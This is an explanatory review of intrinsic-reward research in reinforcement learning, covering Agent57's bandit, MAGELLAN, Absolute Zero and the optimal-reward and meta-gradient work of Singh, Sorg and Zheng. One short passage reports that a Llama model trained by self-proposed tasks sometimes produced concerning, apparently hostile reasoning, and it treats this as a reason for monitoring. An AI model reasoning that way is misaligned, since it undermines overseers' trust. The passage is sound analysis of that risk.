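Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames per second. Skiing gives its reward only at the end and includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate, so the agent has to connect an early mistake with a much later result. Later work reduced the amount of play needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that its agent, MEME, scored 41,049 on the game Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57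 scored 3,094 after a billion.

In the simplest test of the bandit, Badia and colleagues added it to R2D2, which has no intrinsic reward, and let it choose among policies that differed only in their discount factor. The number of games above the human score rose from 52 to 54, and the median score rose from 1,458% to 2,358%, which is higher than Agent57's 1,933%. R2D2 with the bandit fell short only in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which are all hard to explore. Much of the bandit's benefit therefore seems to come from choosing how far ahead to look, and the agent needed curiosity to pass the human score in only a few games.

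They also tested the bandit on agents with curiosity, using ten difficult games. The table compares Agent57 to a version of NGU that has separate value networks but still picks its policies at random. The Agent57 version shown is the closest match to that agent and trains on shorter stretches of play. The table leaves out three games in which the two barely differed.

| Game | Random choice | Bandit | Human |
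| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skiing | −19,818 | −4,279 | −4,337 |
| Private Eye | 63,953 | 80,582 | 69,571 |
| Beam Rider | 151,083 | 244,492 | 16,927 |
| Pitfall! | 15,195 | 16,403 | 6,464 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,540 | 7,967 | 4,753 |
| Solaris | 44,771 | 17,254 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 3,249 | 2,577 | 1,188 |

With the bandit, the agent passed the human score in Skiing and Private Eye, but it scored lower than without it in Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture. Badia and colleagues' preferred summary score caps every game at 100%, so the two gains raise it but the three losses don't lower it. The lower score in Montezuma's Revenge fits the worry that the bandit undervalues exploration, but scores varied so much between runs that the drop could also be chance.

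Much of the gain in Skiing probably comes from the discount factor of 0.9999. R2D2 reached about human level in Skiing when Badia and colleagues fixed the discount factor at that value, but it became unstable across the full set of games. A bandit can choose the value for one game without applying it to the others. Badia and colleagues also used a bandit to pick the policy that plays during evaluation, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that choice from the benefit of better training.

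The bandit's choices varied sensibly between games. In Skiing it soon settled on a long horizon, and in Hero it generally chose a high curiosity weight throughout. In Gravitar, Beam Rider and a few other games, it started with short horizons and high curiosity weights, then moved without a preset schedule towards long horizons and low curiosity weights.

### A blend that the user sets

More recent work has made the blend of rewards an input to the policy. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study agents that train on many tasks so that they can adapt to a new one within a few attempts. Their agent, MetaBFM, has an intrinsic reward that combines two signals. One is a novelty bonus like NGU's, which fades over a series of attempts, so that a place the agent saw in the first attempt is less novel in the second. The other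 is the prediction error of a network that tries to infer how the current environment works, for example which way the wind is blowing. This signal favours experiences from which the agent can still learn about the environment.

MetaBFM trains with varying values of two weights, and its policy receives both as inputs. The first weight mixes the rewards:

r = (1 − β) × r_int + β × r_ext

A higher β means less curiosity here, whereas in Agent57 it means more. The second weight, α, balances this reward against a part of the agent that learned without any task rewards. That part can estimate an unfamiliar reward function from the rewards it observes and then act on the estimate. At α = 1 and β = 0 the agent explores, and at α = β = 1 it follows rewards as it learned to do in training. At α = 0 it relies on its estimate of the reward function.

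On simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent reached new parts of the table in every attempt under the exploring setting, but largely repeated its first attempt under the reward-following setting. In a small grid world with sparse rewards, an agent that explored in its early attempts and then switched did better than one that never explored. Grigsby and colleagues also trained a simulated walker with a reward only for walking forward. At α = 0, it learned at test time to walk backwards and to crouch, which an ordinary meta-reinforcement-learning agent failed to do. But neither α = 0 nor the reward-following setting worked on the five robot-arm tasks held out of training.

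MetaBFM can act under many blends, but a person chooses the blend and can change it between attempts. Agent57 has more control over this choice because its bandit makes it during training. Someone could presumably add a similar bandit to MetaBFM, but the bandit would need a measure for comparing the blends.

### MAGELLAN: predicting its own progress

A bandit can try each of 32 policies often enough to compare them, but goals written in ordinary language can number in the millions, and an agent will never try most of them. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, studied this problem in Little-Zoo, a text-only world they built. The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, reads a goal, such as "grow lion", and a list of the objects present, then chooses actions one by one. To grow a lion, it has to water a seed, feed the grown plant to a young herbivore, and feed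 the grown herbivore to the baby lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent has a limit of 15. The goal is impossible if the scene contains no water.

Little-Zoo has almost 20 million combinations of goals and scenes. Gaven and colleagues trained the agent on 25,000 of them, of which 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. Spreading the 500,000 training episodes evenly would give each goal 20 attempts and waste four-fifths of the episodes on impossible goals.

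Practising where learning progress is highest would use the time better, but 20 attempts spread over all of training are too few to track a changing success rate. The agent could stop regularly and test itself on every goal, but this took too much computation even with 25,000 goals. CURIOUS and several other systems instead grouped similar goals by hand and measured progress for each group. This misses differences between goals in the same group and any skill that carries over from one group to another.

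MAGELLAN learns to predict the agent's success instead. A second copy of the language model reads the goal and the scene, and a small network on top of it outputs a probability C that the agent will succeed. Training moves these predictions towards the actual outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes, which are 1 for success and 0 for failure. Predictions for similar goals tend to change together, so success at growing tomatoes can also raise the prediction for growing carrots. The program keeps old versions of this estimator and compares their predictions with the current ones:

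progress on goal g = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|

Suppose the estimator makes the following predictions.

| Goal | Old prediction | Current prediction | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp the water | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a deer | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Grow a lion, with no water present | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The agent picks goals in proportion to its progress on them, so out of these three it would practise growing deer 96% of the time. It also picks some goals at random, a share that starts at 100% and falls to 20%. Since 80% of the goals are impossible, about 16% of its later practice still goes to impossible goals through random picks alone.

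MAGELLAN uses progress to choose what the agent practises. The policy's reward is still 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose and then improving.

### Comparison with hand-grouped goals

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with a method that used expert knowledge to sort goals into five groups and measured progress in each: one group for each of the four kinds of achievable goal and one for all the impossible goals. The fifth group is a major hint, because working out which goals are impossible is a large part of the problem.

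Over eight training runs, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of goal. Measuring progress separately for each goal did not achieve this, and neither did choosing goals at random. The method with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, although their predictions were about equally accurate. Gaven and colleagues attribute the difference to the random choices both methods make. The method with expert groups chooses randomly among five groups and picks the impossible one a fifth of the time, while MAGELLAN chooses randomly among individual goals and picks an impossible one four-fifths of the time.

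They also measured the gap between the predicted and actual success rates on goals that the agent had never practised:

| Kind of goal | MAGELLAN | Expert groups | Each goal separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The method in the last column predicts 0 for any goal it hasn't tried. Its prediction for carnivores was exactly right only because its agents never learned to grow them. The expert method was given each new goal's group, while MAGELLAN had to infer it from the text. By the end of training, MAGELLAN's estimator had also grouped many impossible goals by what was missing from the scene, such as water or a plant.

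In another test, Gaven and colleagues replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was in the middle of learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, so the agent kept practising that kind of goal and did about as well as with the expert method. When the agent wasn't making progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had no trend to carry over, and the expert method was quicker to find new goals to learn.

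When the estimator generalises between goals, it can treat a difficult goal as an impossible one. Such a goal shows no progress, so the agent practises it only when it is chosen at random. At the end of one run, the estimator had placed a few carnivore goals among the impossible ones. In a variant whose policy and estimator shared their trained weights, the estimator did this with carnivore goals in general, and the agent never mastered them. Gaven and colleagues advise against extending their results to real-world learning because they tested only small models in a controlled setting.

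### Absolute Zero: writing the tasks

MAGELLAN chooses from goals that people generated. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write its own tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, a program might sort a list and return the second number, so that the input [5, 2, 9] gives 5. The model has to work out one of the three parts from the others:

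- In deduction, it predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that makes the program produce the given output.
- In induction, it writes a program that fits given inputs and outputs.

Python runs the programs and checks the answers. This gives the reward a firmer basis than the model's own majority vote, which the related system R-Zero uses.

The same model proposes the tasks and solves them. As proposer, it sees a few of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. It then attempts each new task several times as solver. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

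r_propose = 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

| Solve rate s | Proposer's reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 |

A task earns nothing if the model never solves it or always solves it. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a badly formatted one. A proposal also counts as badly formatted if Python can't turn it into a valid task.

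Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as favouring moderate difficulty. The formula actually gives the most to the hardest task that the model solves at least once. With eight attempts, a single success gives 0.875. Chance moves the best difficulty back towards the middle, because a very hard task usually produces no success at all and therefore no reward. If the model's true probability of solving a task is p and the attempts are independent, the average reward over eight attempts is

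(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

This is highest when p is about 0.26. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the peak moves to about 0.06. So the number of attempts, which people choose, helps determine how hard the tasks become.

Zhao and colleagues want the proposer's reward to reflect how much the model would improve by training on a task, but the solve rate measures only difficulty. If a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that the model can only guess among four possible outputs, the model will be right about a quarter of the time, however long it trains. With eight attempts at the task, the proposer would still receive an average reward of about 0.65. This is the noisy television problem again. The instruction to write varied tasks and the checks on each proposal may remove some such tasks, but the reward formula doesn't penalise them. A direct measure of learning progress would give them a reward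 close to 0.

### Benchmark results and a worrying observation

Zhao and colleagues applied this training mainly to Qwen models, a family of openly available language models. Their best system averaged 1.8 percentage points higher on coding and mathematics tests than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on problems people had selected, in some cases tens of thousands of them.

The model practised only on programming tasks but also improved at mathematics. The general 7-billion-parameter model gained 10.9 points in mathematics, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2. Models that had trained on human-selected programming problems gained only 0.65 points on average. Larger models benefited more, with overall gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

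The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers to the data for this stage of training. The models had already learned from large collections of text and code, much of it written by people, and the results depended on that starting point. The code model began 3.6 points behind the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. The experiments show that a model that is already good at programming can generate useful practice for itself, but not that it could have learned to reason this way without the earlier training.

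When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, it occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning. They call this the "uh-oh moment" and recommend more work on training that takes safety into account.

This is a reason to monitor such systems, but it's weak evidence that self-written tasks make a model dangerous, because it concerns occasional passages from one model. To find the cause, researchers would have to count such passages before and after training, and compare the counts with those from the same model trained on tasks written by people. The reward depends only on the format and the result, so training neither directly encourages nor directly discourages hostile text in the model's reasoning.

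### What was learned and what stayed fixed

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* sorts self-improving agents by what they update and by the signals that drive those updates. In Agent57, MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero, people kept control of the rule that produces the signal.

| System | What it learned | What people set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent57 | Which curiosity weight to use, together with a discount factor | The 32 available pairs, the novelty signal, and points per episode as the measure |
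| MAGELLAN | An estimate of its own success on each goal, and from this its progress | The goals, the test for success, and the rule that practice follows progress |
| Absolute Zero | Which tasks to train on | The three kinds of task, the check by Python, the solve-rate formula and the number of attempts |

Agent57 could set the weight on its novelty reward to zero, but it couldn't replace novelty with a better signal. MAGELLAN couldn't use a signal other than learning progress to guide its practice, and Absolute Zero couldn't correct its own reward formula, which rewards lucky guesses.

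## The optimal reward problem: searching for a better internal reward

Unlike the work on Agent57, MAGELLAN and Absolute Zero, an older line of research does not fix the internal reward in advance. Researchers specify only the final goal, then search many possible rewards for the one that produces the best learners. The reward they find often differs from the goal. For example, an agent meant to eat as much as possible may eat more if its reward also depends on whether it is thirsty.

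### Creatures that inherit an evaluation function

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated creatures could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The creatures lived in a grid world with plants to eat, trees to hide in, and carnivores that hunted them. Each had two small neural networks that took in its surroundings. The action network chose the creature's moves, and its inherited weights changed as the creature learned. The evaluation network output one number for how good the situation was, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life.

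The creature's reward was the change in that number:

r = E(now) − E(one step earlier)

If a step towards a plant raised the evaluation from 0.4 to 0.6, the creature became more likely to take that step again in similar surroundings. However, a high evaluation was not necessarily good for the creature. A creature whose evaluation network favoured carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die before reproducing. Selection therefore shaped the signal that the creatures learned from over the generations.

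This formula has the same form as Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based bonus with γ = 1, but these creatures had no other reward to add it to, so the inherited evaluation alone determined what they learned. The outer criterion was survival under rules that people wrote for energy, injury and reproduction, with no explicit fitness formula.

Ackley and Littman found that populations were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation with both learning and evolution than with either alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that Ackley and Littman did not report statistics or learning rates. They rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature, ending a trial after 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive.

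| Creatures | Average survival of the population (steps) | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The combination of evolution and learning lasted longest, as in the original, but evolution added only about 61 steps over learning alone. The creatures that only learned presumably had random evaluation networks, so most of the benefit didn't depend on an evolved evaluation. Evolution may also need more than 2,000 steps to have much effect. The design of the creatures mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, average survival rose to 1,277 steps.

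*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) also defines success by survival. In its simulations, populations keep updating their own reward function and adjust to new challenges.

### The optimal reward framework

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the search for a good reward into a formal problem with four parts:

- an agent A with a given way of learning
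- a set R of reward functions that the agent could learn from
- a distribution P of environments in which it might live
- a fitness function F that scores a whole lifetime

The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness:

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which agent A learns from reward r in an environment drawn from P. To estimate the score of r, the researchers draw an environment, put an untrained agent in it, let the agent learn from r for one lifetime, and compute F from h. They repeat this and average the results. The agent learns only from r and never receives F.

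The best reward depends on the mix of environments. Suppose reward A leads to a fitness of 100 in forests and 20 in deserts, while reward B leads to 70 in both. If the two environments are equally common, B has the higher average fitness, 70 to 60. If nine environments in ten are forests, A has the higher average, 92 to 70. A different learning algorithm could change these scores, and therefore which reward is best.

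In their 2010 paper, Singh and colleagues require R, the set of candidate rewards, to include one that translates fitness directly, such as 1 for every meal when fitness is the number of meals eaten. The optimal reward therefore can't have a lower expected fitness than the direct translation. This is true by definition, and it doesn't show how much fitness there is to gain or whether the optimal reward would work in environments outside P.

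Singh and colleagues expected the reward to capture what all the environments have in common, such as the need for water. They expected the value function, which the agent learns from scratch in each life, to capture local facts, such as where the water is.

### The hungry-thirsty world

Singh and colleagues tested the framework in a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps. One corner has food and another has water throughout each lifetime, but the corners vary between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step, and fitness is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't itself add to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

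The rewards in the search could depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. That gives four situations, each with a value between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations, with lifetimes of 75,000 steps. This one won:

| Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

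A hungry agent thus gains 0.04 per step by relieving its thirst. This helps because the agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state and updates that estimate from the reward and the estimates for the next state. A reward therefore affects the estimates for earlier states only one step at a time. If only eating is rewarded, the agent first has to drink by chance, reach the food before thirst returns, and eat. After a ten-step walk, it can still eat only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Even after eating, it needs many more trips before the estimate for drinking rises. With the winning reward, the agent gets feedback as soon as it drinks.

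Every reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well, with performance peaking at 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but made this so attractive that the agents ate too rarely.

The winning reward did well partly because its negative values encouraged exploration. The agent's estimates start near 0, so a small negative reward makes any action it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why a reward of 0 for hunger and a positive number for being fed did very poorly. But the best fitness-based reward could also use negative values, and it still did worse than rewards that took thirst into account.

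The reward gives a higher value to being fed and thirsty than to being fed and not thirsty, which makes no obvious sense. Agents were so rarely in either state that Singh and colleagues ignored both when they analysed the thirst penalty. The odd value may be an accident of the search, which is a reason not to read too much into every number in a reward found this way.

### A reward for opening empty boxes

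A second experiment used the same grid but put the food in two boxes. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step, and a closed box contained food. In one version, however, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness.

The best of 54,000 rewards in this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box was worthwhile. Agents with this reward learned where the boxes were and how to open them during the foodless half, and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn after step 10,000 that opening boxes led to food.

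People might call the agents' early behaviour play, and nobody told them to play. The search found that opening boxes was worth rewarding, but Singh and colleagues had already made the state of the boxes one of the few things a reward could depend on.

The experiment also shows a limit of potential-based bonuses. Singh and colleagues note that adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which later learning gradually overwrites. A bonus for opening boxes would help here only if its effect lasted through 10,000 steps without food. More generally, they argue that preserving the optimal policy is of limited use if the agent will never reach it in its lifetime.

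### Why the agent's limits matter

Even when a designer wants meals, a reward for meals alone is not always the best one to give the agent. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute this to the agent's limits. An agent may plan only a few steps ahead, forget what it has seen, rely on a wrong model, or learn inefficiently. A well-chosen internal reward can compensate for such a weakness.

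Sorg and colleagues define an unlimited agent as one that could follow any rule for choosing actions based on its whole history. The best such rule for the designer's reward already includes all worthwhile exploration and practice, so they conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. Starting out ignorant of the environment doesn't change this, because an ideal learner would know how much to explore.

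Singh and colleagues quote a related argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An animal that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but an animal without that understanding could do better by also valuing intermediate things such as eating and sex.

The conjecture assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. If an opponent in a negotiation can inspect the agent's reward, a reward that makes a bad deal look worse than no deal could help even an agent without limits. The experiments don't include such opponents.

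### A forager that can't look far enough ahead

Sorg and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated bird in a 3-by-3 grid, where each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can always see the worm, and the designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

The bird chooses its actions by planning d steps ahead with a model that it learns from experience:

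Q_d(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [r + γ × the largest Q_{d−1}(s′, a′)], with Q₀ = 0

If d is 3 and the worm is more than three steps away, every action has value 0 under the designer's reward, so the bird moves at random. The bird needs to look eight steps ahead to reach every worm by planning.

The search could add a second term to the reward for eating:

r = β_E × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c × (1 − 1/c)

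The variable c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. The second term is 0.5 for an action it last took two steps ago and 0.99 for one it last took a hundred steps ago. With a positive β_c, the bird keeps going where it hasn't been recently, so it covers the corridors systematically until the worm comes within range.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0, the bird doesn't use its reward, so no reward could help. At depth 8 and above, the designer's reward was already optimal. Between those depths, the internal reward helped, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have.

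This fits the conjecture, although the world is tiny and the researchers chose a term that suited the bird's weakness. Their baseline was also an agent at its usual settings, because finding its best settings would have been impractical. Better settings might have produced some of the gain without changing the reward.

In a variant that tests memory, the bird can plan any number of steps ahead but sees the worm only when it reaches the same square. It also doesn't remember which corridors it has already checked.

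| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Designer's reward | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Best internal reward | 745 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 1,153 |

The bird with the designer's reward did far worse than one moving at random. Its model predicted food where the bird had found food before, so the bird got stuck and stopped exploring. The internal reward kept the bird moving, although it didn't correct the model, and the bird then achieved about 65% of what the agent with a proper memory did.

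### When the best reward penalises confusion

Another experiment by Sorg and colleagues is directly relevant to curiosity. In one world, they placed a dark room of two squares in the middle of the grid. The bird couldn't tell which square it was in, so its model kept making wrong predictions about where it would come out. In a second world, a fan blew the bird away from the worm whenever the bird entered one particular square, and the model couldn't represent this.

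The reward could now depend on eating, on how rarely the bird had tried an action, and on how wrong the model had recently been. The error measure averages over time, so errors caused by chance tend to cancel out if the model is correct. The model can't fix most of the error that remains.

In the dark-room world, the best weights were 0.267 for eating, 0.047 for rarely tried actions and −0.963 for model error. The large negative weight penalized the bird when its model predicted poorly, whereas a prediction-error bonus would have given it a reason to linger in the dark room. The small positive weight on rarely tried actions still encouraged the bird to try things early on, when its model was poor everywhere.

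| Reward | Dark room: worms per 10,000 steps | Fan: worms per 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designer's reward | 138 | 335 |
| Best for the dark room | 895 | 782 |
| Best for the fan | 896 | 806 |
| Both sets of weights, rounded | 896 | 801 |
| Best possible detour | 903 | 826 |

A reward tuned in one world worked nearly as well in the other, and so did a rounded version. General signals such as model error may therefore transfer better than rewards tied to particular objects. However, both worlds were small and posed the same kind of problem, a shortcut that the bird couldn't model.

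Sorg and colleagues also tried Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Adding the height of the tip to the reward sped up learning at every setting except the one where the agent's value function was too coarse to use the information.

### Gradient and genetic searches

The experiments so far mostly tried large numbers of rewards and kept the best. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improve one reward during a single lifetime. Their method, called PGRD, works with agents that plan. The agent computes a score for each action from its current reward function and usually picks actions with high scores. PGRD then works out how a small change in the reward's parameters θ would change the plan, and how that change in behaviour would affect the designer's reward:

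effect of θ on the designer's return = effect of θ on the policy × effect of the policy on the designer's return

Sorg and colleagues' method adjusts θ, the parameters of the internal reward, in the direction that raises the designer's return. It changes only the reward function and leaves the planning method the same. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the parameters settle at a stable point, typically a local optimum, so a different starting reward might lead to a better result.

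PGRD also makes it harder to distinguish a reward from a policy. With a planning depth of 0, the reward for an action is its score, so learning the reward is the same as learning the policy. Sorg and colleagues proved that a reward with a separate value for every combination of observation and action can make up for an arbitrarily bad model. But when a reward this flexible encodes the right behaviour case by case, it is hardly a goal any more.

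Genetic searches keep a population of candidate rewards, discard the weaker ones and make altered copies of the rest. According to Singh and colleagues, Elfwing and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in 2008 to find potential-based bonuses along with settings for the learning algorithm. Genetic programming evolves small programs, so it can change the form of the reward as well as its numbers. In 2010, researchers tried this in the hungry-thirsty world with a system called PushGP, and early results suggested that it could search efficiently.

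### What each candidate costs

A genetic search tries fewer rewards than an exhaustive one, but it still has to run agents with each reward it tries. In the hungry-thirsty world, testing each of the 3,240 rewards for a single lifetime takes 243 million steps, or about 7.7 years for a physical robot taking one step per second. A single lifetime is also a poor sample, because the layout and the agent's early luck vary. In the boxes world, testing each of 54,000 rewards for 10,000 steps in each of 200 environments would take 108 billion steps, and Singh and colleagues also tried each reward with several learning rates and amounts of exploration.

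The number of candidates grows quickly as rewards become more detailed. With ten possible values for each situation, four situations allow 10,000 rewards and twenty allow 10²⁰. Singh and colleagues kept their searches manageable by leaving the agent's location out of the reward and choosing the candidate values from experience with the task. The search was automatic, but people had first narrowed the candidates to a small set they expected to include good rewards.

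PGRD avoids most of this work because it learns at every step instead of waiting for a life to end. But it depends on receiving the designer's reward along the way. In the foodless half of the boxes experiment, that reward is always 0, so PGRD would have no evidence that opening boxes is useful. The exhaustive search could find this out because it scored each reward only after the agent's whole life, including the half in which the boxes had food. Meta-gradient methods, which follow the effect of a reward through the agent's learning updates, are designed to get more information from each lifetime.

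## Training a reward network through the agent's own learning

PGRD worked only for agents that plan. When an agent learns its policy, a change to the reward affects its behavior only after it updates that policy. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) worked out how to calculate this delayed effect using the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the agent's later performance with respect to the reward's parameters, taken through the agent's learning updates.

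### Following a reward through one update

The method applies to policy-gradient agents, which adjust the policy's parameters θ so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. If J_in is the expected intrinsic return and α is the step size, one update is

θ′ = θ + α × ∂J_in/∂θ

The agent estimates the derivative from its own experience:

∂J_in/∂θ = average of [G_in × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ]

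Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and G_in is the intrinsic return that followed the action.

The designer cares about J_ex, the expected extrinsic return of the updated policy. Changing the parameters η of the reward network doesn't change how the task is scored, so η can affect J_ex only through θ′. The chain rule therefore gives

∂J_ex/∂η = ∂J_ex/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The term ∂J_ex/∂θ′ measures how much a small change in the updated policy would change the extrinsic return, and ∂θ′/∂η measures how much a small change in the reward would have changed the updated policy. The second term equals α × ∂²J_in/∂η∂θ, and second derivatives like this one need a lot of computation for large networks. The outer loop then moves η a small step in the direction that raises J_ex.

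### A two-armed bandit by hand

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, arm 1 and arm 2. It pulls arm 1 with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. Arm 1 gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and an intrinsic reward of η, while arm 2 gives nothing. The step size α is 1, and η also starts at 0.

1. The expected intrinsic return is J_in = pη. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p) = 0.25, so ∂J_in/∂θ = 0.25η.
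2. The update gives θ′ = 0 + 0.25η, so ∂θ′/∂η = 0.25.
3. The expected extrinsic return after the update is J_ex = sigmoid(θ′). With η = 0, θ′ is also 0, so ∂J_ex/∂θ′ = 0.25.
4. The meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

The meta-gradient is positive, so the outer loop raises η. With an outer step size of 10, η becomes 0.625. If a new agent starts at θ = 0 and learns from this reward, one update moves it to θ′ = 0.156, and it then pulls arm 1 about 54% of the time. If arm 2 had carried the extrinsic reward instead, the meta-gradient would have been −0.0625, and η would have become a penalty for arm 1.

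With η = 0, the agent's update didn't change its behaviour, but the outer loop still got a useful signal. Getting the same information by exhaustive search would have required training a second agent with a different η.

The signal weakens as the policy becomes more certain. At θ = −4, the agent pulls arm 1 only 1.8% of the time, both slopes shrink to about 0.018, and the meta-gradient shrinks to 0.0003, which is 200 times smaller. The agent therefore provides the least information about how to improve the reward when it has a firmly established bad habit, which is also when it most needs a better reward.

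In practice, the agent also has to estimate the derivatives from samples. If it never receives any extrinsic reward, the basic estimate of ∂J_ex/∂θ′ is 0, and so is the estimated meta-gradient. To save data, Zheng, Oh and Singh estimate both derivatives from the same episode, with a correction for the change in policy. In the bandit, using a single pull for both gives an average estimate of 0.125, twice the true value, because both estimates are high whenever the agent pulls arm 1. Averaging each derivative over 16 pulls before multiplying lowers the average estimate to about 0.066. The 2020 method avoids the problem by evaluating each updated policy on the next stretch of play.

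### Atari games and simulated robots

The 2018 algorithm, LIRPG, trains its policy on a weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, r_ext + λ × r_int, but trains its reward network only to raise the extrinsic return. The reward network receives the current observation and outputs an intrinsic reward between −1 and 1 for each action.

Zheng, Oh and Singh added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient learner, and trained it on 15 Atari games for 50 million steps each. The table gives the differences in score, normalised by human scores.

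| LIRPG compared with | Games where LIRPG did better | Median difference | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2C alone | 15 | 14% | 2% to 189% |
| A2C with a constant bonus for staying alive | 13 | 6% | −11% to 179% |
| A2C with a bonus for rarely seen images | 14, with one tie | 7% | 0% to 62% |

The gains over A2C alone probably look larger than they are. For each game, Zheng, Oh and Singh tried 24 combinations of two settings for LIRPG and reported the best, while A2C kept its default settings. With only five runs per agent, the best of 24 combinations will look somewhat better than A2C by luck alone, which could explain the gains of 2% to 5% on five of the games. They also tuned the staying-alive bonus on only two games. The 189% gain on Up'n Down is harder to explain this way.

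The test on simulated robots was fairer because it used the same settings for all five robot bodies. It ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and gave the agent its summed reward only every 20 steps, which made the reward harder to learn from. Over ten runs of a million steps each, adding LIRPG to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, improved results on four bodies and worsened them on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

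In another version, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone. It did about as well as with the mixture on three bodies, worse on the one-legged hopper and better on the two-legged "cheetah". A constant bonus for staying alive could not have produced these results, because it does not reward moving forward. The reward network had therefore learned something about the task.

### A reward that reads the whole lifetime

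The LIRPG reward depends only on the current observation and action, so it can't reward novelty, which depends on where the agent has already been. LIRPG also trains the reward alongside a single policy on a single task, so it isn't clear whether the learned reward would help another agent. In their 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues redesigned the method to address both problems.

Their recurrent reward network reads the agent's history across episodes, including the states, the extrinsic rewards and the ends of episodes. Each lifetime starts with a new task and a new random policy, and only the reward network carries over. The policy never learns from the extrinsic reward directly. It learns from the output of the reward network, which the outer loop adjusts to raise the lifetime return:

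∂J/∂η = average of [G_life × ∂ log π(a | s)/∂θ × ∂θ/∂η]

The same chain rule applies as before, but θ is now the result of all the updates so far in the lifetime. If an action leads to a high lifetime return, the outer loop changes the reward so that the agent's earlier updates would have made that action more likely.

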